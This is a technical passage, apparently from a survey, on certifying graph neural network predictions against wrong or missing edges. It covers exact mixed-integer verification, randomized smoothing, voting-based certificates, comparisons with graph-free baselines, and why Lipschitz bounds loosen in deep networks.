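For a very small graph, trying every possibility is enough. A graph with ten nodes has 45 pairs of nodes, so 45 graphs are one flip away from it, 990 are two flips away and 14,190 are three flips away. Including the original, there are 15,226 graphs, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. A typical graph in the Enzymes collection has about 33 nodes and 528 pairs, which gives 24.5 million graphs within three flips. Allowing a fourth flip multiplies that number by about 130.

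### Edges and ReLUs as yes-or-no variables

Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, turn the search for a harmful graph into a mixed-integer program. This is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every pair of nodes gets a variable $A_{uv}$ that is 1 if the edge exists and 0 otherwise. The global budget is then a linear condition:

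$$\sum_{uv\notin E}A_{uv}+\sum_{uv\in E}(1-A_{uv})\le r.$$

Summing over the neighbours of node $v$ means adding the products $A_{uv}h_u$ for all nodes $u$, where $h_u$ is a hidden feature. The linear relaxation replaced each product with four inequalities, which are exact here because the edge variables must be 0 or 1.

A ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$ needs its own yes-or-no variable $s$ if the range $[l,u]$ of $z$ includes both signs:

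$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le z-l(1-s),\qquad y\le u\,s.$$

Here $s=0$ means the unit is off, and $s=1$ means it passes its input on. If $s$ could take any value between 0 and 1, these inequalities would describe exactly the triangle from the linear relaxation.

The solver first lets every yes-or-no variable take fractional values, which gives a linear program and a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the solver has certified the label. Otherwise it picks one of the variables, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and solves both. It keeps splitting branches with negative bounds until every remaining branch has a positive bound or it finds an actual graph with a negative margin.

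### Ranges that respect the budget

The number of branches depends heavily on the limits $l$ and $u$. Suppose a node in a ten-node graph has three neighbours, and each neighbour can contribute between $-1$ and 2 to its sum. If the budget is ignored, all nine other nodes could be neighbours, so the sum lies between $-9$ and 18. If only one edge at the node may flip, it has at most four neighbours, and the range shrinks to between $-4$ and 8. In a branch where the solver has already deleted one of the three edges, the budget is used up and two neighbours remain, so the range is $-2$ to 4.

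Hojny and colleagues calculate such ranges for every layer before the search starts. A second version also updates the ranges in each branch. Narrower ranges make the relaxations tighter, and a range that no longer includes both positive and negative values fixes the variable for that ReLU.

The experiments used three-layer GraphSAGE-type networks, which sum over neighbours and apply separate weights to the node's own features. The networks had 16 features per node in each layer and classified whole graphs from MUTAG and Enzymes. Edges could be added or removed, with a global budget of 1% to 10% of the edges and a time limit of two hours per case. On Enzymes, with the open-source solver SCIP, ranges that account for the budget raised the number of solved cases from 5,579 to 5,831 out of 5,915 and cut the average time from 606 to 231 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi solved 5,895 cases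 in 75 seconds on average. Updating the ranges during the search did not help overall, because the extra inequalities also take time to process.

The perturbation sets were narrower than the global budget alone would allow. In the main tests, a node with the highest degree in its graph could have two flips, a node with one link fewer could have one, and all others could have none. Since each flip counts toward the limits of both nodes it involves, only links between these high-degree nodes could change. The tests also considered only one rival class. This is enough for MUTAG, which has two classes, but Enzymes has six, so a full certificate there requires a proof against each of the five rivals.

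Exact verification also assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers round numbers. Hojny and colleagues excluded 85 of 6,000 Enzymes cases and 291 of 1,880 MUTAG cases because the solvers returned different verdicts. According to Lu and colleagues, the Gurobi version can wrongly report that no harmful graph exists, which would produce a false certificate.

To verify predictions for single papers in Cora and Citeseer, Hojny and colleagues allowed only link deletions, up to ten in total and five per paper. The programs for a two-layer network therefore include only papers within two steps of the one being classified, and the solver finished every case almost instantly. Allowing additions would make every other paper a possible neighbour.

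### Adding one layer at a time

GNNev, the solver of Liu and colleagues, also handles networks that take the mean or the maximum over neighbours. The mean is harder to encode than the sum because the number of neighbours is unknown too. The program must therefore include a product of two unknowns, the number of neighbours and the mean, and constrain it to equal the sum. For the maximum, GNNev uses a function built into Gurobi.

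The mean and the maximum each need their own ranges. In an example by Liu and colleagues, a node has one certain neighbour, two that may be removed and two that may be added. A budget of one flip narrows the range of the mean from $[-1.67,\,3.33]$ to $[0.5,\,3.25]$ and that of the maximum from $[-3,5]$ to $[2,5]$.

One of the published formulas for the maximum is wrong. Suppose a node's certain neighbour has the value 0, a doubtful neighbour has 5 and a possible addition has 7. Deleting the doubtful edge and adding none leaves a maximum of 0, but the formula gives a lower limit of 5. The formula applies only to nodes with at least one certain neighbour, so the error cannot affect tests in which every edge can be deleted. It can affect tests with added edges, so certificates for the maximum in those tests are sound only if the program uses the correct limit.

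GNNev first calculates the feature ranges for all layers. It then encodes only the last layer and lets its input features take any values within their ranges. If no such values change the label, the label is safe and the solver can stop. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer, keeps the inequalities it has already derived, and solves again. A solution corresponds to a real graph only once all layers are encoded. Starting from the last layer saves work because the number of nodes involved usually grows quickly with each step away from the target.

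Liu and colleagues trained networks with two or three layers and 32 features per node on Cora, Citeseer and two fraud-detection graphs, Amazon with 11,944 nodes and Yelp with 45,954. They limited verification to 300 seconds per node. With three layers, summation and up to two deletions, GNNev and the Gurobi version of Hojny's program both solved all 2,708 Cora cases, in averages of 5.1 and 13.9 seconds. On Citeseer, GNNev solved all 3,312 cases and the Gurobi program solved 3,307, but with up to 50 deletions GNNev solved slightly fewer, 3,295 compared with 3,305. In a separate test on Cora with summation, encoding all layers at once instead of working backwards raised GNNev's average time only from 7.8 to 9.2 seconds, so working backwards probably explains just part of its speed advantage.

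For added edges, the tests allowed one randomly chosen candidate per node. GNNev solved every case on Cora, Amazon and Yelp, but it failed to solve 152 Citeseer cases with max aggregation and a budget of ten.

In a two-layer network that sums over neighbours, 2,584 of the 2,708 Cora labels were safe from one rival class after any single deletion, and the same 2,328 were safe after any ten deletions and any 50. Networks that average over neighbours were clearly less robust than the others in most of the deletion tests. Averaging has an advantage in the Lipschitz bounds, but small margins can outweigh it.

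### Searching without a general solver

RobLight, a program by Lu and colleagues, works without a general solver. It starts from an incomplete graph in which every fragile pair is unknown, and applies two quick tests. The first runs the network on the completion closest to the received graph, which may already produce a different label. The second calculates ranges for the scores over all completions and certifies the label if the predicted class always has the highest score. If neither test is conclusive, the program picks an unknown pair and splits the problem into two branches. In one branch the pair keeps its received status, and in the other it flips and uses up one unit of the budget. Once the budget is used up, only one graph remains, and the program runs the network on it.

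Much of the speed comes from details that a general solver cannot easily exploit. After each decision about an edge, the program recalculates only the nodes that the edge can affect. It begins with the edges closest to the target node, where a decision changes the most. It also multiplies features by the weights before summing over neighbours. Suppose a doubtful neighbour has the features $(1,1)$ and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. Summing first gives each feature a separate range, which allows the neighbour a contribution anywhere between -1 and 1. Multiplying first gives exactly 0, which is the neighbour's true contribution whether or not the link exists.

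Lu and colleagues compared the three programs on four-layer networks that used summation and had 32 features per node. They tested deletions with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, considering one rival class and setting a time limit of 300 seconds. The tests used the citation networks and three small graphs of university web pages. Hojny's program ran with SCIP. The table gives the share of cases that each program solved.

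| Data set | Cases | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hojny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10,832 | 99.7% | 69.3% | 82.3% |
| Citeseer | 13,248 | 99.8% | 92.0% | 97.6% |
| Cornell | 732 | 100% | 85.7% | 94.4% |
| Texas | 732 | 99.7% | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| Wisconsin | 1,004 | 98.4% | 76.5% | 84.1% |

On Cora, RobLight took an average of 0.5 seconds for the cases it solved, compared with 27 for GNNev and 54 for Hojny's program. It solved more than 99% of the Cora cases that used mean or maximum aggregation and considered all rival classes. The tests on whole graphs allowed up to five edge additions or deletions and 600 seconds. With sum aggregation and one rival class, RobLight solved all 1,128 MUTAG cases and 3,396 of 3,600 Enzymes cases.

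Switching off all the optimisations raised the average time on Cora from 0.007 to 10.2 seconds on cases that every variant could solve. Leaving out only the ranges that respect the budget, the main advance in Hojny's work, made no difference. This is probably because the test allowed ten flips per node, while Cora papers have only two incoming links on average, so the budget rarely ruled anything out.

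RobLight can also calculate the true radius of a label, as it did here for deletions. For the four-layer network with summation on Cora, a single deletion could change 580 of the 2,708 labels. Another 349 had a radius of one, 172 a radius of two, and 142 a radius between three and seven. No permitted set of deletions changed the prediction for 1,442 labels, and 23 cases were unresolved after 600 seconds. Many of these labels are fragile, so a small certified radius does not necessarily mean that the proof is loose. Results were similar for the network that averages, where one deletion could change 535 labels and no permitted set could change 1,418. The weakness of averaging in the tests by Liu and colleagues therefore does not hold for every trained network.

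### What a negative answer contains

If a label is not robust, an exact method returns a graph that is within the budget and changes the network's prediction. Anyone can check this by running the network once on that graph, without trusting the solver. A certificate of robustness cannot be checked so simply, and its validity depends on the solver's arithmetic.

The librarian can also use the counterexample to decide which citations to look up. Suppose deleting two citations changes the class of her paper. If she confirms that one of them is genuine, she can remove it from the set of fragile pairs and run the solver again. She repeats this until she has either a certificate that relies on the citations she has checked or a set of citations whose deletion changes the class, none of which she could confirm.

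The solver may return an unlikely counterexample, because it accepts any graph in the set that changes the label. The counterexample may also contain more flips than necessary, because the search stops at the first such graph. Calculating the true radius avoids the extra flips by finding the smallest number that changes the label.

### Networks and errors outside the reach of these programs

None of the three programs covers Kipf and Welling's network with uncertain edges, because its weights $1/\sqrt{d_ud_v}$ are not linear in the edge variables. Attention weights are not linear in them either, and smooth activation functions are not piecewise linear, as ReLU is. The exact results therefore apply to different networks than most of the relaxations in the previous section.

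RobLight assumes that the features are correct. The other two encodings allow errors in features and edges together, but the published tests mostly cover errors in edges. None of the three lets an attacker add new nodes. For single nodes in large graphs, the tests cover only deletions or a short list of possible additions. They therefore handle false citations much better than missing ones, because a missing citation could involve any other paper. In October 2025, Lu and colleagues knew of no tool with reported exact results for networks with more than four layers or more than 32 features per layer.

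### Graphs of any size

In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove that, for graph classifiers that sum over neighbours and use ReLU, no algorithm can always decide whether some graph, of any size, makes a given classifier produce a specified output. Nor can any algorithm always decide whether all such graphs receive the same class.

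Sälzer and Lange's proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Given a set of tiles, each with one word on top and another below, the task is to find a sequence of tiles that spells the same text in both rows. With the tiles (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), the order 1, 3, 1, 2 spells "aabbaaabb" in both. Sälzer and Lange represent a solution as a graph with two chains of nodes, one for each row, and construct a network that outputs 0 exactly when the graph encodes a valid solution. An algorithm that could tell whether some graph makes the network output 0 would therefore solve Post's problem. The proof needs graphs of unlimited size because there is no way to know in advance how long a solution might be.

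Exact verification of node classification is decidable if the node degrees have an upper limit. A node's output depends only on its computation tree, and with limited degrees there are finitely many tree shapes. For example, there are 20 with two layers and at most three links per node. For each shape, the graph network becomes an ordinary neural network, which existing algorithms can check. The result covers infinitely many graphs and allows the features to vary within linear limits.

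Neither theorem limits what one can prove about a bounded number of edge flips. The perturbation set is then finite, so running the network on every graph in it always gives the answer, for whole graphs as well as single nodes. However, finding the answer can take too long. Lu and colleagues show this with a node whose neighbours carry whole numbers, for example 3, 5, 8 and $-11$. The network uses two ReLUs to calculate the absolute value of the neighbours' sum, and changes the label if the result is below ½. The sum is 5, so deleting the link to the neighbour with the value 5 makes it 0 and changes the label. Finding a harmful deletion therefore means finding numbers among 3, 5 and 8 that add up to 11, and no known algorithm does this quickly for every long list of large numbers. The difficulty arises when the number of allowed flips grows with the graph. If it is fixed at three, the number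 of graphs to check grows only with the sixth power of the number of nodes.

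## Certificates from random noise and from voting

Almost every certificate so far uses the network's weights, so it covers only certain architectures and usually gets looser with depth. The alternative is to treat the network as a black box and certify a new classifier built around it. This classifier runs the network on many altered copies of the graph and returns the most frequent answer, much as multiplicative smoothing does for feature masks. One edge flip can change the vote by only a limited amount, whatever the network outputs for each copy.

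### Random edge flips

Write the graph as a list $s$ of bits, one for each pair of nodes. Random noise keeps each bit with probability $\beta$ and flips it with probability $1-\beta$, independently of the others. If $f$ is the network, or base classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(s)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\left[f(s\oplus\epsilon)=c\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ marks the bits that the noise flips and $s\oplus\epsilon$ is the resulting noisy graph.

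Suppose that $\beta=0.8$ and that $f$ assigns class $c$ to 90% of the noisy copies of the received graph. The correct graph differs from the received graph by one edge. A certificate requires a bound on how far the 90% can fall when the noise is applied to the correct graph instead.

Only that one pair matters, because the noise treats all other pairs alike in both cases. The pair has its received status in 80% of the noisy copies of the received graph, but in only 20% of the copies of the correct graph. Noisy graphs in which the pair has its received status therefore become a quarter as likely, and all others become four times as likely. The worst base classifier answers $c$ where this loses the most votes. It answers $c$ on every graph in which the pair has its received status, which accounts for 0.8 of the 0.9. The missing 0.1 has to come from the other graphs, which make up 0.2, so it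 answers $c$ on half of them. With the noise starting from the correct graph, the share of $c$ is then

$$0.2+\tfrac12\cdot0.8=0.6.$$

No base classifier does worse. If one answered $c$ on fewer graphs of the first kind, it would have to answer $c$ on more of the second kind to keep its 90% probability of answering $c$, and those graphs become more likely. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests, a set with a fixed probability under one distribution is least probable under another when it contains the outcomes whose probability falls by the largest factor.

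With two wrong pairs there are three kinds of noisy graph:

| Wrong pairs that have their received status | Share of copies of the received graph | Share of copies of the correct graph |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| one | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| neither | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The worst-case classifier assigns outcomes to $c$ from the top row down until they total 0.9, taking 0.64 from the first row and 0.26 from the second. Under the correct graph, these shares become 0.04 and 0.26, so $c$ could receive as little as 0.30 of the votes. A class is sure to win only with more than half the votes, so the certified radius is 1.

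Bounding each rival class separately can improve this. If Cora's other six classes share the remaining 10% equally, each has about 1.7%. In the worst case, all of a rival's votes lie in the last row, where they become 16 times as likely, and its share rises to about 27%. This is below 30%, so the label is also safe after two flips.

More noise also increases the radius. With $\beta=0.6$ and the same 90% of the votes, the radius rises from one flip to ten, but it is hard to get 90% of the votes when the noise flips two fifths of all pairs.

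In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Binghui Wang and colleagues prove that the radius is tight. For any larger number of flips, they construct a base classifier with the same vote shares for which the smoothed label changes or ties, so no one can certify more flips from the vote shares alone. This classifier is artificial because its answer depends on exactly the pairs that are wrong. An ordinary network, once smoothed, probably tolerates more errors than the certificate covers, but proving this would require knowing something about the network.

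### The price of sampling

Nobody can run $f$ on every noisy graph, so the vote shares have to be estimated from a sample. Wang and colleagues normally draw 10,000 noisy graphs. From the counts they calculate a lower bound on the top class's share and an upper bound on each rival's, such that all the bounds hold at once with a probability of at least 99.9%.

In the example with $\beta=0.8$, certifying one flip requires a lower confidence limit above 0.875 on the top class's probability. If the top class gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes and there are seven classes, the limit is about 0.889. The worst-case probability after one flip is then 0.56, compared with 0.60 if the raw vote share of 0.9 were used, and is still above the required 0.5. With 90 of 100 votes, the limit falls below 0.8 and the flip can't be certified.

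Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower limit is only 0.9991, which certifies six flips at $\beta=0.8$. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so certifying all 2,708 Cora papers could produce two or three false certificates on average.

In their Cora experiment, Wang and colleagues smoothed a graph convolutional network with $\beta=0.7$ and considered errors only in the links of the paper being classified. With 50,000 samples, certified accuracy on 100 test papers was 55% for five flips, 50% for ten and 49% for fifteen. The decline is slow, but noise at this level gives each paper about 812 random links, while a typical paper has four real ones, so the network can hardly have learned much from the citations. At $\beta=0.5$ the noisy graph is independent of the received one. The smoothed classifier therefore uses only the words of the paper,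 and certified accuracy is the same for every number of flips.

### Separate noise for edges and non-edges

Applying the same noise rate to all node pairs can add more edges to a sparse graph than it originally had. A graph with 2,000 nodes has about two million pairs, so flipping just 1% of them adds about 20,000 edges, which gives each node about 20 extra neighbours on average. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, where 1% noise adds about 28 random links to each paper, compared with an average of six real ones.

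Such noise is also too weak to certify much. At a noise rate of 1%, certifying a prediction against one flip requires the network to give the same answer on 99.5% of the noisy graphs, and certifying it against two flips requires 99.995%. A sample of 10,000 graphs cannot establish the second figure, even if the network gives the same answer on all of them.

Bojchevski and colleagues therefore delete each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and add each absent edge with a separate probability $p_+$. In a sparse graph, $p_-$ can be large while $p_+$ stays small. For example, with $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.001$, a node with four edges in a 2,000-node graph keeps on average 1.6 of them and gains about two false ones.

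Suppose the top class again has 90% of the votes, and consider a correct graph that lacks one of the received edges. That edge is missing from 60% of the noisy copies of the received graph and from 99.9% of the noisy copies of the correct graph. Noisy graphs without the edge are therefore 1.665 times as likely under the correct graph, so the 10% of votes for other classes can grow to at most 16.7%. With three such edges the factor is $1.665^3\approx4.6$, and the other classes can reach 46%. With four edges the factor is 7.7, which could give the other classes a majority, so the certificate covers up to three deletions.

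The certificate covers only one added edge. If the correct graph contains an edge missing from the received one, this edge appears in 40% of the correct graph's noisy copies, compared with 0.1% of the received graph's. In the worst case, the classifier assigns all copies with this edge to other classes, which raises their share to 46%. With a second missing edge, at least one of the two appears in 64% of the copies, and the label is no longer guaranteed. Raising $p_+$ to 0.1 extends the certificate to three added edges, but the noise then adds about 200 random edges to each node.

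Covering $r$ flips of unknown kind requires checking every way of dividing $r$ into additions and deletions. Each check involves only $r+1$ kinds of noisy graph, regardless of the graph's size. In earlier tight methods, the number of cases grew with the square of the number of bits, which would be about $10^{13}$ for Cora. The method of Bojchevski and colleagues also covers errors in binary features and works for any graph network, including those that classify whole graphs.

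### Different noise for different pairs

Using two rates is a special case of choosing the noise separately for each pair. Certificates of this kind are called structure-aware because the number of flips they tolerate depends on where in the graph the flips occur.

For example, suppose the noise leaves each doubtful pair unchanged with probability 0.6 and every other pair with probability 0.8, and the top class has 90% of the votes. The Neyman–Pearson argument then certifies the prediction against up to ten flips among the doubtful pairs, or one flip elsewhere. It does not certify the prediction against one flip of each kind, because the top class might then keep only 47% of the votes.

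Pairs that are certainly correct need no noise. Leaving them out restricts the perturbation set to the fragile pairs $F$ of Bojchevski and Günnemann and avoids adding many random edges to a sparse graph. If the librarian has a list of 100 doubtful citations, noise with $\beta=0.6$ flips 40 of them on average and leaves the rest of the database intact. But the certificate guarantees nothing if one of the trusted citations is false. Two graphs that differ at a pair without noise never produce the same noisy copy, so a single flip there could change every vote.

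### Many labels at once

A collective certificate bounds how many labels a single set of errors can change. Such certificates are possible for edge flips as well as for the wrong features that Chen and colleagues studied. Suppose the noise only deletes edges, and ten papers are so far apart in the graph that no edge can affect two of them. Each has a certified radius of three deletions, so none of their labels is individually certified against 12 deletions. But changing one label takes at least four deletions near that paper, so 12 deletions can change at most three of the ten labels.

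For papers whose neighbourhoods overlap, the worst case is the set of $r$ flips that exceeds the radius of as many papers as possible. Finding it is an integer program, and any upper bound on the optimal value gives a valid certificate. Noise that adds edges makes the argument harder, because a random edge can link two distant papers. A deletion near one may then change some of the votes for the other, and the certificate has to account for how often this happens.

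### Repairing the noisy graphs

The noise needed for a large radius often severely reduces the network's accuracy. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *AuditVotes* that adding edges with probability 0.1 lowers accuracy to below 50%. They keep the strong noise but try to undo its damage before passing the graph to the network.

AuditVotes first rewires each noisy graph, removing edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adding edges between similar ones. The simplest version measures similarity by how many words two papers share, and two others learn the measure. The same certificate applies because the Neyman–Pearson bound holds for any base classifier, including one that rewires the graph before running the network.

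The second step discards votes about which the network is unsure. Suppose that $\beta=0.6$ and the votes split 60% to 40%. One flip could reverse this to 40% and 60%, so there is no certificate. Now suppose the filter discards 40% of the votes, leaving 55% for the top class and 5% for the other. The worst case after one flip is then 37% to 7.5%, so the label is safe. A flip can also change which votes the filter discards, but the argument still holds if discarded votes count as votes for an extra class that cannot win. Lai and colleagues prove that a certificate remains possible for any filter that depends only on the noisy graph.

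On Citeseer, with up to 20 added edges, rewiring raised ordinary accuracy from 14.7% to 70.9%. Rewiring and filtering together raised certified accuracy from 14.7% to 72.6% and added less than 1% to the running time. However, the 14.7% baseline is below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among Citeseer's six classes. The baseline's ordinary and certified accuracy were also equal, as they would be for a classifier that gives every paper the same label. AuditVotes's fivefold increase is therefore measured against a method that had already stopped working at this noise level.

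Lai and colleagues train on a graph that excludes the test papers, because a network trained on the whole correct graph could memorize it and appear robust when somebody later alters the graph.

### Dividing the graph among voters

Voting certificates divide the edges among several subgraphs instead of adding noise. Each subgraph contains all the nodes and features but only its own share of the edges. The network classifies the target node in every subgraph, and the most frequent class becomes the prediction.

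A hash function, which turns any text into a seemingly random but reproducible number, assigns each edge to a subgraph based on the names of its two nodes. The assignment does not depend on which other edges exist, so adding or deleting an edge changes only one subgraph and at most one vote.

Suppose that 41 votes go to the winner and 12 to the runner-up. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give it to the runner-up. After 14 changes the result is at worst 27 to 26, so the label is safe, while a fifteenth change could make it 26 to 27. In general, with $n_a$ votes for the winner and $n_b$ for the runner-up, the certificate covers

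$$M=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certificate involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty. With $T$ subgraphs, it can never cover more than $T/2$ changes.

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extends this method to errors in nodes and their features. Dividing the edges as above gives a weak certificate for a false node, because a node with 50 edges can appear in 50 subgraphs. The paper's second design splits every edge into two directed ones and puts all the edges that leave a node into the same subgraph. A false node can then send messages in only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote for any other node, however many edges it has. The same holds for a node with wrong features. The proof covers only the effect on other nodes. If the node being classified has wrong features, they are wrong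 in every subgraph, and all the votes may change.

In this design, a false link between $u$ and $v$ alters two subgraphs, one for each direction, but changes at most one vote for each node. In the subgraph that contains the links leaving $u$, node $v$ normally sends no messages, so the error does not spread beyond $v$. If the links leaving both nodes are in the same subgraph, only that subgraph changes.

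Voting is much faster than sampling. On Cora-ML, AGNNCert took about seven seconds to certify predictions, while a smoothing method for false nodes took 1,658 seconds because it used 50,000 noisy graphs. On a network of Amazon products with 2.4 million nodes, AGNNCert with 80 subgraphs increased the time for a test run from 1.1 to 107 seconds and lowered accuracy from 72% to 68%.

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% for 200 errors. By their formula, this requires at least 400 subgraphs, more than the 30 and 300 they give as their default settings. Using so many subgraphs leaves a typical paper isolated in nearly all of them, which explains much of the result. A paper with six links, about the average on Cora-ML, has links in at most six subgraphs. In the others, the network can use only the paper's own words. AGNNCert applies the same network to every subgraph, so these votes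 are identical. With 400 subgraphs, at least 394 votes go to the label that the network gives to the isolated paper, and the certificate covers at least 193 errors whatever the network has learned.

By the same argument, with 30 subgraphs, any paper with fewer than 15 links receives the label that the network would give it without any links. Most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than 15, so their certificates are true, but their citations have no influence on their labels. In denser graphs, such as those of Amazon products, the links can still decide the vote.

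### Errors during training

A certificate for fixed weights cannot guarantee what a network trained on the correct graph would have predicted. Voting can provide that guarantee, but for a different classifier made up of many separately trained networks.

Li, Pang and colleagues present PGNNCert in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025). It divides the edges in the same way as AGNNCert but trains one network on each subgraph. If edges are divided individually, a wrong edge affects the training of only one network and so changes at most one vote. The other networks end up with the same weights as if the graph were correct, provided that training is deterministic, with fixed random seeds. If the vote were 41 to 12 and the received graph had at most 14 wrong edges, the librarian would know that training on the correct graph would have produced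 the same label.

The design with directed links is less favourable for node classification. A wrong link alters two subgraphs and therefore the training of two networks, and either network may then predict a different class for any node. Each wrong link can thus change two votes, so a lead that withstands 14 changed votes is guaranteed to withstand only seven wrong links.

With 60 subgraphs on Cora-ML, PGNNCert had a certified accuracy of 58.8% for a perturbation size of 25. Li and colleagues also attacked the classifier with Metattack, a method that searches for harmful changes to the training graph. Accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1% when the attack changed 40 edges and nodes, which is more changes than any certificate with 60 votes can cover. The attack may not have found the worst changes, so the certificate may be tighter than this result suggests.

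Dividing the graph into subgraphs lowered ordinary accuracy by only a few points. On Cora-ML, a graph convolutional network trained on the whole graph reached 73%, and PGNNCert reached 68% with either design. On Pubmed, the ordinary network reached 86%, and the two designs reached 83% and 85%. Li and colleagues conclude that dividing the graph does little harm. They do not consider how well a network would do without any edges.

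### Comparison with a classifier that ignores the graph

A network that uses only the features of a node makes the same prediction for every graph. Its certified accuracy for structural errors equals its ordinary accuracy, however many errors there are and whether they occur before or after training. The network needs no proof of robustness and takes little compute to train. A certificate for a graph network is useful only where it gives higher certified accuracy than this baseline.

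In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared PGNNCert with a simple two-layer network that uses no graph. They ran the published code for the design with directed links, using the same training and test split and 60 subgraphs. PGNNCert did worse than the simple network on every data set. They did not test the other design but report that the two designs perform similarly against wrong edges.

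The reason is again that dividing a sparse graph leaves few connections. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues found almost no connections left with more than 50 subgraphs. With more than about 30, a vote among networks trained on the subgraphs was less accurate than the network without a graph. Using more subgraphs allows a certificate to cover more errors, but it also removes the information that the certificate was meant to protect.

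They also measured how much the graph contributes to uncertified accuracy. APPNP in the table is an approximate version of the PageRank model PPNP.

| Data set | Network without a graph | Graph convolutional network | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Pubmed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

A structural certificate can add at most the difference between the first column and the others. On Citeseer, the graph convolutional network did worse than the network without a graph, so no certificate for it could have been worth having. The graph's contribution also depends on the training data and the design of the network. In the experiment by Navarro and colleagues, the real citations on Pubmed improved accuracy by only 0.2 points. The baseline must therefore use the same data, labels, and split into training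 and test nodes.

This comparison is especially important for AuditVotes, which builds new edges from the features. The more the rewired graph depends on the features, the closer the method comes to a classifier that ignores the recorded edges.

A constant answer can serve as a baseline for classifying whole graphs. On a dataset with two classes, such as MUTAG or Proteins, always naming the more common class is right at least half the time for any number of flips. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on MUTAG, certified accuracy was below half, at 45% for five flips and 40% for fifteen. On Proteins, the better of the two PGNNCert designs had a certified accuracy barely above half for five wrong edges (51.8%) and far below it for ten (26.0%).

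Gosch and colleagues propose improving on the baseline by adding edges to each subgraph. They first train a network on the subgraph's few remaining edges and use it to predict the class of every node. They then connect nodes that the network confidently assigns to the same class, often adding many times more edges than the original graph contains, and train a second network on the denser graph. They process each subgraph separately, so a wrong edge still changes only one vote. With 800 subgraphs, the certificate can cover up to 400 wrong edges.

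On Cora-ML this raised the accuracy of the vote to around 76%, about two points above the network without a graph, so even here the citations contribute little to the certified result. The method also assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. On artificial graphs it began to help when this was true of 60% of the edges, and it worked well when the share was above 70%. In Cora the share is 81%, but it could be much lower in a fraud network, where fraudsters mostly deal with honest customers.

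### The original network remains uncertified

Smoothing and voting certify only the new classifier they construct. The original network may make a different prediction on the received graph. Even if the two predictions agree, a single wrong edge may change the network's prediction while the vote stays the same.

The worst base classifier in the first example shows how this can happen. It predicts $c$ on every graph in which a certain pair has its received status, including the received graph, but on only half of the graphs in which that pair is flipped. The correct graph may be in the other half. In that case, one flip changes the base classifier's prediction, while the smoothed classifier still predicts $c$ with 60% of the votes.

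If the librarian already uses a network and wants one of these certificates, she has to replace the network's answers with the result of the vote. Smoothing requires thousands of runs for each prediction and usually a network retrained on noisy graphs, while PGNNCert requires training dozens of networks. She also has to accept the new classifier's accuracy, and on a sparse graph such as Cora-ML, a network that uses only the papers' words may be more accurate.

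## Why the bounds are loose for deep networks, and what tightens them

Certifying the original network rather than a vote requires bounds calculated from its weights, and these often become useless after a few layers. Sometimes this is because the network is fragile, but in other cases the bound is far larger than any change the network could produce.

Most research on this problem concerns wrong features, but it also applies to wrong edges. A structural error changes the features that leave one layer, and the later layers pass this change on. Let $\nu_l$ be the largest change at any node when only layer $l$ uses the other graph, and let $R_l$ be the Lipschitz constant of the layers that follow. By the telescoping argument, the output at any node changes by at most

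$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}R_l\,\nu_l.$$

If we bound both factors by products of layer norms, using $\nu_l\le w^lB\eta$ and $R_l\le w^{L-l}$, we get the earlier bound $Lw^LB\eta$. Any tighter bound on either factor tightens the certificate.

### Layers that stretch different directions

A matrix norm measures only the largest stretch, so the product of two layers' norms is the correct constant only if the direction the first layer stretches most reaches the second layer in the direction that the second stretches most.

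Suppose the first layer multiplies two features by 2 and 0.5, and the second multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. Together the layers leave positive features unchanged, and the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the product of the norms is about a million, and the true constant is still 1.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analyse the effect of this misalignment. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it can only partly turn the output of one layer towards the direction that the next layer stretches most. For two random directions in a very wide layer, they prove that even the most favourable choice of slopes leaves a factor of $1/\pi$. If every matrix stretches one direction far more than the others, the product is therefore too large by a factor of about $\pi$ for each activation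 layer, or about 97 in total for five weight matrices and 30,000 for ten.

Their algorithm SeqLip removes part of this error by finding the worst slopes between each pair of neighbouring layers. They tested it on networks with two input features and 20 units per layer, which are small enough to find the constant almost exactly by a grid search over the inputs:

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
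|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is five times too large with four layers and over a thousand times too large with ten. For AlexNet, an early deep network for image recognition, SeqLip lowered the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million. But 5.5 million is not a proven bound, because for large layers SeqLip uses a greedy search and keeps only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix.

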